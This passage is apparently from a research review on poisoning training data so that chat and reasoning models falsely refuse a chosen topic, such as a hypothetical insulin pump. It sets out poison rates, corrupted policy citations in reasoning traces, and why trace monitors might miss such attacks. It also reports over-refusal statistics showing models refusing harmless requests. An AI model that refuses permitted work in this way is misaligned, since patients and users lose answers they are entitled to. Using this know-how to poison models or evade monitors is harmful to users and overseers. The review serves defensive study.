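Al Mamun and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. When 200 of the 10,000 examples (2%) were poisoned, Llama2-7B refused an average of 68% of questions about the four targets. With 1,200 poisoned examples, the refusal rate rose to 90.5%, so most of the effect came from the first few hundred.

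The poisoning rate in these experiments is a share of the whole training set, including the ordinary Alpaca examples. The answered comparison questions also seem to count as poison, since Al Mamun and colleagues give them as one reason their rates are high. For men and the Democratic Party, the attack produced roughly one answered question for each refusal. If the answered questions do count as poison, only about half of the 1,200 examples were refusals, and a 2% rate could mean as few as 100 refusals.

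Al Mamun and colleagues point out that safety examples typically make up only about 3% of a training set, so attack examples amounting to 2% of the whole set are a large number by comparison. In their experiment, 200 attack examples combined with 300 safety examples would make up 40% of the total. A developer who kept safety data in a separate dataset would probably notice if that much of it concerned one political party. In a dataset the size of STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples, 200 poisoned examples would make up 20%.

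An attack's success may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes this claim in its title. If this holds for targeted refusals, adding clean data would lower the poisoning rate without giving much protection. Al Mamun and colleagues cannot settle the question because they varied the amount of poison but kept the total at 10,000 examples.

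Far fewer poisoned examples were enough when the target was narrower. To block only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data, or 20 examples. Llama2-7B refused 73% of the targeted questions, about the same share as it had for broader targets with ten times as much poisoned data. Llama3.1-8B, a newer model, refused 76%.

A broad target needs more data because people can ask about it in many contexts. Questions about a political party might concern its history, candidates, finances or position on dozens of issues. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that the model continues to answer in contexts that the poisoned examples did not cover. If each context needed about 20 examples, a target with ten contexts would need about 200, but some of the learning would carry over between contexts, so the number should grow more slowly.

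The two figures are only roughly comparable because the 68% figure is an average over four targets, while the 73% figure is for one. If the narrower test also used 100 questions, its margin of error was about nine percentage points, so the small difference between the figures means little. The paper doesn't report a separate refusal rate for questions about the Democratic Party on other issues, so it is unclear whether the refusals stayed within healthcare policy or spread beyond it.

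Small amounts of poisoned data can also change behaviour other than refusal. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an earlier attack, virtual prompt injection, which raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40% by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. That attack changed the tone of a model's answers without making it refuse, so it supports the claim that small amounts of poison can be effective, but not the specific figures for refusals.

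An insulin pump is probably a narrow target, because patients ask about a limited range of things, such as tubing, batteries and alarms, and most will use the brand name. An attacker might therefore need tens of examples instead of hundreds. But none of the targets in Al Mamun and colleagues' main experiments was a product. Huang and colleagues did target a product name, ChatGPT, with about 60 corrupted examples, but they attacked a safety classifier.

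### How far the results apply to reasoning models

Al Mamun and colleagues used small, old models. The four in the main experiment have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and even Llama3.1-8B is well behind current systems. The evidence on whether newer models resist poisoning better is mixed. GPT-4o was much harder to poison than GPT-3.5, but Llama3.1-8B was no harder than Llama2-7B. Li and colleagues likewise found little difference between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B for most triggers.

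Al Mamun and colleagues also trained their adapters for 100 epochs, so the model saw each example 100 times. AutoPoison used three epochs, and Li and colleagues used five. With 20 poisoned examples, the model sees a poisoned example 2,000 times over 100 epochs, compared with 60 times over three. An attacker who trains and publishes an adapter can choose to train it this long, but someone who slips examples into a public dataset can't control the training and might need many more examples to get the same result.

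The test questions may have made the attack look more reliable than it would be in use. Al Mamun and colleagues generated both the training and the test questions, so the two sets could resemble each other in style and subject. Real patients would make spelling mistakes, leave out the pump's name or mention it halfway through a long message. AutoPoison was tested more strictly in this respect, because its 15,011 test instructions were written by people and differed noticeably from its machine-written training data.

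The largest gap in these experiments is that the models wrote no reasoning trace, so they could begin refusing with the first word of the answer. A reasoning model would first have to write a trace, often hundreds of words long, and might recognise while writing it that the question is harmless. The experiments also didn't follow the poisoning with reinforcement learning against a written policy, which could have penalised the false refusals.

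## Why refusal is easy to teach

Between 20 and a few hundred poisoned examples made chat models refuse most questions about a chosen topic. Al Mamun and colleagues think so few were enough because the models could already refuse requests. Safety training had taught them to refuse harmful ones, so the attacker only had to make an existing behaviour more common. Refusing also depends on a decision early in the response. Once the response starts with an apology, the model can complete the refusal as it did before the poisoning. An attacker who wanted false statements about an insulin pump would have to change the whole response.

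Safety training may work partly by strengthening a tendency to refuse that models already have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, already refuse some requests, though the mechanism is much weaker.

### Measuring the change

Al Mamun and colleagues express their argument in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the two distributions cover a model's possible responses to a question before and after poisoning. The KL divergence is the average, over all responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability and measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if responses that used to be rare have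 become common.

Suppose a model refuses a question with probability *p*, and an attacker wants to raise this to *a*. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of every possible refusal by *a*/*p* and the probability of every other response by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*). The model then refuses more often, but when it refuses it uses the same words as before, and when it answers it gives the same answers. Al Mamun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of this change is

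*D*(*a*, *p*) = *a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)).

If the model already refuses 1% of the time and the attacker wants 90%, the KL divergence of the poisoned model from the original must be at least 0.9 ln(90) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats. The same formula gives the minimum divergence needed to make any other kind of response common. The table shows the minimum for reaching 90% from several starting rates.

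| Starting probability | Cost of reaching 90% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 nats |
| 1% | 3.8 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.0 nats |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 nats |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 nats |

Each tenfold drop in a response's small starting probability adds about 2.1 nats to the change needed to teach it. Teaching a refusal that starts at 1% therefore takes a much smaller change than teaching a false claim that the model would make only once in a million responses.

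The 1% figure may make refusal look easier to teach than it is. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the original models refused at most 1.25% of everyday requests, but an average can hide large differences between requests. If the chance of refusing a routine question about pump tubing is 1 in 10,000, raising it to 90% is roughly twice as hard as it would be from 1%.

### When refusal is the cheaper option

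To compare refusal with other behaviour, Al Mamun and colleagues add a second term. An attacker who wants a particular new set of answers has to make that kind of answer common and may also have to change the mix of answers within it. If such answers start with probability *q*, the total change required is *D*(*a*, *q*) + Δ, where Δ ≥ 0 measures the change to the mix. They conclude that refusal requires no more change than the alternative if refusal was at least as likely to begin with, or if Δ is greater than zero.

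The first condition works only if the model does not already refuse more often than the attacker wants. The proof includes this requirement, but the proposition omits it. The requirement matters little in practice because an attacker who wants more refusals meets it automatically.

The second condition is not enough to establish that refusal requires the smaller change. Suppose half of a model's answers about a pump already mention a drawback, and the attacker wants 90% of them to. That requires a change of 0.37 nats plus Δ. Raising refusals from 1% to 90% requires 3.8 nats, so refusal is the smaller change only if Δ is more than about 3.45 nats. If the attacker is content with the drawbacks that the model already mentions, Δ is zero, and a slight change of emphasis would keep it small. The proof for this condition shows only that *D*(*a*, *q*) is no greater than *D*(*a*, *q*) + Δ, and it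 never uses the probability of refusal.

The attacker may also need to change what the model's refusals say. The 3.8-nat figure applies if the attacker will accept any refusal the model is likely to write, but the corrupted pump trace cites a particular medical rule. If only one in a thousand of the model's existing refusals would cite that rule, the starting probability falls from 1% to 1 in 100,000, and the change needed rises to 10 nats. Teaching the model to refuse for a specific false reason could therefore take nearly as much change as teaching it a new behaviour.

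The mathematics supports only the claim that refusal is usually easier to teach a model than behavior it would almost never produce. Slightly slanted answers can be even easier to teach. Al Mamun and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their discussion, noting that the difficulty of teaching biased content depends on how far it departs from the model's usual answers.

KL divergence also doesn't measure how many examples an attacker needs. The proposition considers each question separately, but a model uses the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to answer all of them. Training it to refuse questions about one pump may therefore affect its answers about other pumps. The proposition cannot explain how refusals stay limited to the chosen topic.

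### The 100-prompt comparison

Al Mamun and colleagues tested their idea on Llama2-7B, which had already had safety training. They trained only an adapter, once with 100 prompts paired with refusals and once with the same prompts paired with answers that the original model would not be expected to give. They tracked the training loss (a measure of error) and the size of the changes to the adapter. They report that refusal required smaller changes, but they present the results as curves without giving numbers.

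The experiment compares refusals with answers that were unlikely by design, which is the comparison most favourable to refusal. A test with slightly slanted answers would have been more informative. The refusals also consisted largely of standard phrases, and a model can learn a repeated phrase quickly whether or not it already knows how to refuse. Training a model to answer all 100 prompts with the same unfamiliar sentence, or repeating the experiment on a model with no safety training, would help to separate the effect of repetition from that of already knowing how to refuse.

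In their federated learning tests, Al Mamun and colleagues also measured how far each participant's update moved from the previous combined model. Updates that taught refusal on one topic moved less than those that taught the model to answer harmful requests, and less even than those from honest participants. This fits the idea that refusal requires little change, but as with the first comparison, repetitive training data might produce the same pattern.

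There is some direct evidence that repetition matters. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful requests and compared the gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights. The gradients for different harmful requests were very similar, while those for ordinary requests varied much more. They point out that refusals are often highly repetitive, so their effects on the model can add up. If poisoned refusals use the same phrases as genuine ones, the developer's own safety examples might reinforce them, though nobody has tested this.

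### How harmless wording becomes tied to refusal

The same effect can make a model refuse harmless requests without any poisoning. For a harmless prompt that looks risky, Chen and colleagues define a preference for refusal:

*m* = ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer).

A small training step on harmful requests changes *m* by approximately η(*g*<sub>refuse</sub> − *g*<sub>answer</sub>) · *g*<sub>harmful</sub>, where η is the step size, *g*<sub>refuse</sub> and *g*<sub>answer</sub> are the gradients for refusing and answering the harmless prompt, and *g*<sub>harmful</sub> is the combined gradient for the harmful requests. The dot product measures how well two gradients line up. If *g*<sub>harmful</sub> lines up better with *g*<sub>refuse</sub> than with *g*<sub>answer</sub>, the model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

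They then took harmless examples that look risky and tried removing the part of each example's gradient that overlapped with the main refusal directions. The model answered 72% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, compared with 66% after ordinary fine-tuning. This modest gain supports their explanation, but the model still refused more than a quarter of the prompts.

Refusal can also spread early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked three prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model: one harmful, one that only looked harmful and one ordinary. The model soon began to over-refuse. The paper attributes this to similarities between prompts, which let training on one affect the model's response to another.

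*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* defines a refusal trigger as the harmless wording left in a harmful request after removing the harmful intent. Unlike a backdoor trigger, a refusal trigger gets into the training data by accident. In one example, a user asks for help making a testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate these harmless phrases with refusing too.

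The researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful training requests into harmless ones that kept as much of the wording as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less similar to the original. The last version of the filing-cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

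The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training. In that training, refusals of harmful requests had a weight of 20%, and normal answers to harmless requests had a weight of 80%. Llama3-Uncensored is a version of Llama 3 altered to refuse less.

| Harmless request | Llama3-Uncensored, before | After | Llama2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
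| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail removed | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details removed | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Rewording the requests barely changed how often the models refused them, so the models had learned more than exact phrases. Removing several details changed the refusal rate much more. The Llama3 results are clearer than the Llama2 results because Llama3 rarely refused any version before training. Llama2 was already more likely to refuse the versions closest to the harmful originals, which explains part of its pattern. When refusals had all the weight, Llama3-Uncensored refused at least 96% of every version, but a model that had learned to refuse everything would do the same.

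The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of harmless requests with those of the refusal triggers. The harmless requests that Llama2 refused were, on average, closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation, although it does not prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

The paper's most practical result is that the choice of harmless training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. When safety training included about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, Llama3-Uncensored refused 96% of school maths problems and 99% of database questions. When it instead included only 248 harmless requests based on the refusal triggers, the model refused 1% and 5%. The smaller set was therefore much better for teaching the model which part of a request mattered. However, the success rate of harmful requests on one test was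 8.0% with the smaller set, up from 1.4% with Alpaca, though still far below the 85.7% before safety training.

The paper overstates this improvement when it says that refusals fell below their original level, since no refusal rate did so in the experiment it describes. For example, Llama3-Uncensored refused 17% of a difficult set of harmless prompts before safety training and 59% after training with the matched requests. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for keywords, which could miss unusual refusals or count some useful answers as refusals.

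The matched requests work like the answered questions about other groups in Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoned data, but here they help the developer instead of the attacker.

The two studies differ on how much ordinary instructions help. Al Mamun and colleagues kept refusals largely confined to gamers and lawyers without matched questions, but in the refusal-trigger study, 22,000 ordinary instructions did not protect even maths problems from refusal. One possible reason is that the poisoned questions had a recognisable subject, while harmful requests in safety data cover many subjects and share less wording. The models and training methods also differed, so the comparison cannot establish why the results differ.

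Refusal spread less widely with reinforcement learning. When the refusal-trigger researchers used it with the Alpaca examples, Llama3-Uncensored refused no maths problems and only 2% of database questions, but it still refused 98% of the difficult harmless prompts. A routine question about pump tubing is more like the maths and database questions, so the model might not refuse it by accident. A poisoned example about the pump would directly teach the model to associate that topic with refusal.

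The wording of the refusal also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the statement of refusal from the reason that follows it, and found that the statement contributed significantly to false refusals. According to Joad and colleagues, training on reasons instead of standard refusals reduced these errors without making the model less safe. Giving a reason might help an attacker confine refusals to the chosen topic, but Kim and Kim studied genuine rather than poisoned safety data.

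### What the refusal direction explains

Studies of how chat models work internally also suggest that refusal is easy to turn on. A model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can calculate a "refusal direction" by averaging the activations for prompts the model should refuse and subtracting the average for prompts it should answer. According to Joad and colleagues, a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues found that removing one such direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

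Joad and colleagues tested whether models use the same direction for all refusals. In three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calculated directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. Many of the directions differed substantially, but adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything.

The model already refused half of the harmless test prompts. Adding any of the 11 directions raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate to at least 93%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left the rate at 47%. The choice of direction mostly affected the reason the model gave. Some directions made it mention harm or illegality, while others made it say that it was not human or did not understand.

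Turning refusal off was less simple. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 kinds of request stopped 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Removing a direction based on a single kind usually stopped far fewer. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core but also have features specific to their subject and style. An attacker could perhaps use that core without teaching the model a new way to refuse.

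Wanted and unwanted refusals also overlap in the model's weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained reasoning model into the model it was based on. After they copied the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, the model refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. After they instead copied the weights of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, it refused only 8 harmful prompts and 2 harmless ones. These are not ordinary refusal rates, because Zong and colleagues had selected prompts on which the two original models differed. A second pair of models showed less over-refusal, which suggests that the overlap depends on the training.

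To refuse on only one topic, a model needs a way to recognise that topic as well as a general refusal direction. Adding the direction for every prompt would make the pump assistant refuse questions about all pumps, and about unrelated subjects such as the weather. Zong and colleagues describe Conditional Activation Steering, a 2024 method that works from outside the model and adds a refusal direction only when a prompt's activations match a chosen condition. Poisoning would have to build a similar connection between topic and refusal into the weights.

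Al Mamun and colleagues looked for such a connection in a poisoned Llama2-7B. They compared its activations on 100 questions about the Democratic Party, which it refused, and 100 about other topics, which it answered. The resulting direction was strong for the first group and weak for the second, and they describe it as a new refusal direction. However, the groups differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused, so the direction might represent the Democratic Party rather than refusal. Adding it to unrelated prompts would show whether it causes refusals. Comparing it with the direction for harmful requests would show whether the attack reused the model's existing way of refusing.

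## What the written reasoning adds

The poisoned chat models learned to refuse questions about a chosen topic without first writing any reasoning. A corrupted reasoning trace takes more work to produce than a bare refusal, so an attacker would need a reason to include one. The trace might make the refusal more reliable, extend it to questions that the poisoned examples did not cover, or make it look legitimate. No known study has tested this directly by training one copy of a model on false refusals alone and another on the same refusals with corrupted traces. The available evidence comes from studies of how traces affect ordinary refusals and of traces poisoned for other purposes.

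### How much the trace decides

A corrupted trace can strengthen a false refusal only if traces affect whether the model refuses. The refusal might instead be determined as soon as the model processes the question, with the trace only justifying it afterward. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation from larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with deliberative alignment, so it is the closest of the four to the models this attack would target.

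The researchers collected 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate traces and then five answers following each trace. A judge model, which did not see the traces, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of the five scores for each trace. If the trace fully determined the score, the second figure would be zero.

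| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers | Spread with the trace held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the trace fixed cut the spread by about half in the two R1 models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this drop comes from the way the measure works. Suppose one answer in 25 scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0. The overall spread is 0.196. If the answers are grouped by trace, four of the five groups have no spread and the fifth has a spread of 0.4, so the average within groups is 0.08, a drop of 59% even though the traces made no difference. The results for the R1 models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

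The drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way. In all four models, different reasoning traces also led to opposite outcomes for some prompts, while answers that shared a trace almost always agreed.

In one of these prompts, which looks harmless, the user asks GPT-OSS-20B which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger suicidal feelings, as a worried friend might. The model wrote five reasoning traces, and the researchers sampled ten responses after each. Two traces led to a full answer every time, and the other three led to a refusal every time. The traces split the same way for a request for help with a post arguing against surrogacy. On questions like these, a poisoned example that made the model write more traces that lead to refusals would probably make it refuse more often.

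Still, the reason given in a trace may not be what causes the refusal. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked about equipping an illegal drug laboratory. In its trace, the model cited a policy on "Illicit behavior", restated the rule and concluded that it must refuse. The user saw only a short apology. The researchers then removed the model's refusal direction. In the new trace, the model suggested that the laboratory might be a legitimate research facility, and it complied. Removing the direction had changed both the model's stated reasons and its decision. Training on corrupted policy citations might similarly make the model more inclined to refuse, and the model might then supply a rule that fits.

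### When the decision forms

In the insulin pump example, the false step comes partway through the reasoning trace, so its effect would depend on whether the outcome was already determined by then.

To find out when outcomes become fixed, the researchers chose 32 prompts for each of two models on which the trace clearly determined the result. They cut each trace off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each point. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was usually fixed within the first few sentences, often after just one, while in GPT-OSS-20B it became fixed gradually over the trace.

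Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For a prompt requesting instructions on identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers averaged 0.98 over 15 attempts when its trace began with the model trying to work out how someone might do this. They averaged 0.00 when the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The paper lists nine openings, for several harmful requests, that describe someone "asking" for something, and none averaged more than 0.07. Openings that presented the task as the model's own usually scored much higher, up to 0.99.

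The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The two identity-theft openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 on the Qwen model. The researchers suggest both models inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, but they tested transfer in only one direction and did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself. If they are right, a fault in a popular teacher model's reasoning traces could appear in models from several developers.

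A corrupted policy citation might therefore do little to cause a distilled model's refusal. If the pump's brand name made the model begin its trace as it does for harmful requests, the refusal could be decided before the model cited any rule, and the citation would mainly make the refusal look justified. In a model like GPT-OSS-20B, a false classification halfway through the trace could matter more, but the model would also have more opportunity to recover from it. This contrast is based on only one model of each kind, and the two differ in size as well as training.

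### Whether a way of reasoning spreads

Some researchers argue that poisoned traces should teach a behaviour more efficiently than poisoned answers. An answer shows the model what to do in one situation, so an attacker who cannot predict users' questions needs many varied examples. A trace also shows the steps that lead to the answer, and a model might apply those steps to new situations. A few traces that treat questions about the pump's tubing as requests for treatment advice might also affect how the model responds to questions about its batteries or about taking it on a plane. The main doubt is whether the model would learn to apply the reasoning or only to imitate its style.

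Chaudhari and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effects of poisoned traces can spread. In most of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples after altering the traces of ten chemistry problems. They then asked the model 100 questions on the subject they wanted to influence and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

| Planted content | Subject of the test questions | Success rate |
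|---|---|---|
| Recommendation of a made-up textbook | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| Recommendation of a particular VPN (a service that conceals internet traffic) | Online privacy | 69% |
| False idea about a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43% |
| False idea about how much privacy VPNs give | Online privacy | 22% |
| Use of an unverified software library | Code for collecting data from websites | 98% |

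The software test used a larger collection, with 200 altered traces among 20,000 programming examples. In the two chemistry tests, the planted content never appeared in answers on other subjects.

Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the traces, so the changes in behaviour must have come from the traces. The privacy results also show that traces attached to chemistry problems can change answers on an unrelated subject. However, the altered traces contained material about the target subject, so the model did not have to work out a view on VPNs from chemistry alone. The experiment therefore shows that the content of a trace can affect answers to very different questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a general habit of reasoning.

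The planted behaviour was also hard to remove. The recommendations appeared about 80% of the time regardless of how many tokens the model could use for thinking. False ideas became less common as the thinking limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but returned at 4,096 and above. Three more epochs of training on clean data lowered one success rate only from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, training on preferred solutions to maths problems lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's score on a maths test from 63.8% to 51.2%. More reasoning or ordinary further training might therefore also fail to remove a corrupted policy citation.

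None of these experiments tried to induce a refusal, which withholds the answer rather than adding a textbook recommendation to it. Misapplying a policy is also more like accepting a false idea than adding a recommendation, because the model probably already knows that changing a pump's tubing is routine. Chaudhari and colleagues think false ideas spread less well because they compete with correct information from the model's earlier training. If that also holds for false policy citations, 22% to 43% may be a better guide than 79%.

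An attacker who wanted refusals would have two advantages that these experiments lacked. Models can already refuse requests, and the attacker could put false refusals about the pump directly into the training data instead of relying on transfer from another subject. The traces would then only need to extend the refusals from some questions about the pump to others.

### How narrowly a reasoning model can learn to refuse

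Developers' attempts to make a model refuse only part of a topic give some idea of how precise an attacker could be. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They used the model's own reasoning traces and refusals as training data.

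Training on about 40,000 refusals, with no harmless examples, raised the refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, which were not written to test political persuasion, from 2% to 74%. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the training worked very well.

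Adding harmless requests to the training data made the refusals much more precise. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, a harmful one that the model should refuse and a harmless counterpart that it should answer. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs kept out of training. Without harmless counterparts in the training data, the model refused 91.88% of the harmful requests and 32.94% of the harmless ones. After they added about 5,000 counterparts, it refused 87.72% of the harmful requests and 4.16% of the harmless ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 59 to 84 percentage points.

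A reasoning model can therefore learn a fairly precise boundary within a topic. The boundary for the insulin pump might be easier to learn because the brand name marks it, whereas Qwen3-8B had to judge the user's intent. An attacker who supplies only refusals risks discovery, since users would soon notice a refusal rate as high as 74%. But refusals would probably spread less if a small number of poisoned examples were mixed with a developer's ordinary data than if the model were trained on 40,000 refusals alone.

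López-Ávila and colleagues did not train a version without reasoning traces, so their results do not show whether the traces helped the model find the boundary. They also studied only one topic, mostly with one model and one set of training options.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* provides more direct evidence that safety reasoning can make a model refuse too widely. Its two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 41.2% (SafePATH) and 36.4% (STAR-1) of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 1.6% before that training. The training also improved safety. In one test of openly stated harmful requests, both versions fulfilled none, while the original model fulfilled 28%.

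SafePATH trains the model on a short safety primer intended to steer its reasoning early, while STAR-1 trains it on complete traces that apply a policy. Their results differ by 12 prompts, which could be due to chance. Training on the complete traces thus gave harmless requests little or no extra protection. This fits the finding that the first sentence of a trace can determine the outcome in a distilled model, although the comparison did not test that explanation.

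Larger models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. In *R1-ACT*'s tests, R1 models trained on STAR-1 answered 34.0% of harmless prompts at 1.5 billion parameters, 66.8% at 7 billion and 88.0% at 14 billion. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), which introduced another set of safety-trained R1 models, found a similar trend in the original R1 models. These refused 18.0% of harmless XSTest prompts outright at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.8% at 14 billion. All these models are small by current standards, so the 36% and 41% figures may not be typical of leading systems.

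The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the test. *RealSafe-R1* reports that its training slightly increased refusals of safe prompts. But *STAR-S* (2026), which averaged several over-refusal tests, found a high rate for RealSafe-R1 and a low one for STAR-1.

The rules a model reasons over also affect how often it refuses. *STAR-S* trains models to reason over a set of safety rules. When the researchers left out the general rules, over-refusal rose from 11.64% to 15.87% in one 14-billion-parameter model and from 14.07% to 18.67% in another. The safety scores changed by less than one point. A corrupted rule might likewise increase false refusals without affecting the scores developers watch most closely.

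Adding a reason to the refusals in a model's training data does not necessarily make the model refuse fewer harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained with 256 safety examples, answered 48% of harmless XSTest prompts when the examples contained only a statement of refusal, 71% when they contained only a reason, and 39% when they contained both. With 512 examples, the figures were 32%, 75% and 37%. In all six cases, the model complied with at most 6% of harmful requests.

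The benefit of training on reasons alone disappeared when a standard refusal accompanied them. A corrupted trace followed by a short apology is closer to reasons plus a refusal than to reasons alone. The comparison is imperfect because the reasons in that training appeared in the answer, not in a trace before it. Still, it suggests that an attacker could not count on the written reasoning to confine refusals to one pump.

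### Whether models question the rules they cite

Writing a trace gives a model a chance to detect that a rule does not fit the question. In a related study, *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined whether models help people get around rules that do not deserve to be followed. They used 1,290 invented requests about rules set by governments, employers, landlords, schools and others. In most cases, the rule had an obvious defect, such as coming from a body with no authority to make it, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. The rest involved sound rules, for comparison.

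The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about defective rules or justified exceptions. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or other options but not the help requested. The rate was still 59.6% after excluding requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. The models distinguished between sound and defective rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade sound ones.

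Recognising the problem with a rule made little difference to whether the models helped. They discussed the problem in 57.5% of all their replies to these requests and in 56.5% of their refusals, which implies about 61% of the replies that did help. Human reviewers found that the judge model overcounted such discussion, so the true rates are probably lower. Turning on reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 more likely to help either. It assisted with 9.7% of these requests with reasoning and 9.9% without.

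A model that misapplied a medical-safety rule to the pump might similarly write that the question was routine and still refuse. But the rules in this study came from third parties, whereas a safety specification comes from the model's developer. Not all of the 75.4% count as over-refusal, since a developer's policy might allow the model to decline to help people break rules. Pattison and colleagues judged the final replies, not the traces.

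The pump case may be easier for a model to get right because the medical-safety rule is sound. The model only has to notice that the rule does not cover a question about tubing. It would not need to decide that the rule was unjust or that whoever made it lacked authority.

### How a trace can expose the attack

A reasoning trace may reveal what caused a refusal, giving a reviewer more to examine than the refusal alone. In one set of experiments, researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3 so that it made harmful choices when a trigger appeared. The training examples contained no traces, but the model wrote them during testing. When the backdoor worked, the trigger appeared in the trace as a reason for the harmful choice 100% of the time for Singapore, 60% for the greeting "heyyy" and 25% for the year 2026.

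The researchers also added a second, irrelevant feature that looked like a trigger. Qwen3-32B mostly named the real one, which suggests it was not simply citing anything unusual in the prompt. A smaller distilled model failed this test. The explanations could be false, as when the model wrote that fraud and corruption might be acceptable in Singapore. A monitor could still flag such a strange reason without any information about the backdoor.

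Poisoned training data that cites a policy would be harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. The Qwen3 models had to come up with their own explanations, whereas a model trained on corrupted traces would learn a respectable one. Mentioning the brand of pump would not look suspicious either, because the patient had asked about it. Mentioning a separate trigger, such as one hospital's template, would look more out of place, but nobody has measured how often a model would do this after learning to cite a policy instead.

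Some researchers have considered how an attacker might make a model secretly loyal to a person or organisation. They argue that poisoned reasoning is easy to detect because its purpose is written out. Traces that taught the model to serve that person or organisation would have to mention their interests. Anyone reading the training data could see this, and a monitor could look for the same reasoning once the model was in use. The researchers note that this assumes the monitor is trustworthy.

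The argument is convincing for secret loyalty but much less so for false refusals. The purpose stated in the pump trace is to keep patients safe, which is a goal the developer wants the model to have. The attacker may want to harm the manufacturer, but the model can misclassify a question about tubing without referring to that aim, so a monitor that checks for bad intentions would find none.

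## Denial of service, censorship and discrimination

The attacker behind the poisoned pump assistant may want to harm the manufacturer, but the patients go without answers. False refusals can do three kinds of harm. In denial of service, a user or business cannot get work done. In censorship, nobody can get information on a subject from the model. In discrimination, the model serves one group of people worse than another.

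One false refusal can deny service, censor information and discriminate. A nurse who relies on the assistant to answer patients' messages has to write the replies about that pump by hand. A patient choosing between pumps learns less about the excluded brand and may buy a rival's. If doctors prescribe that brand mostly to children, children get worse service than adults, even though age plays no part in the refusal.

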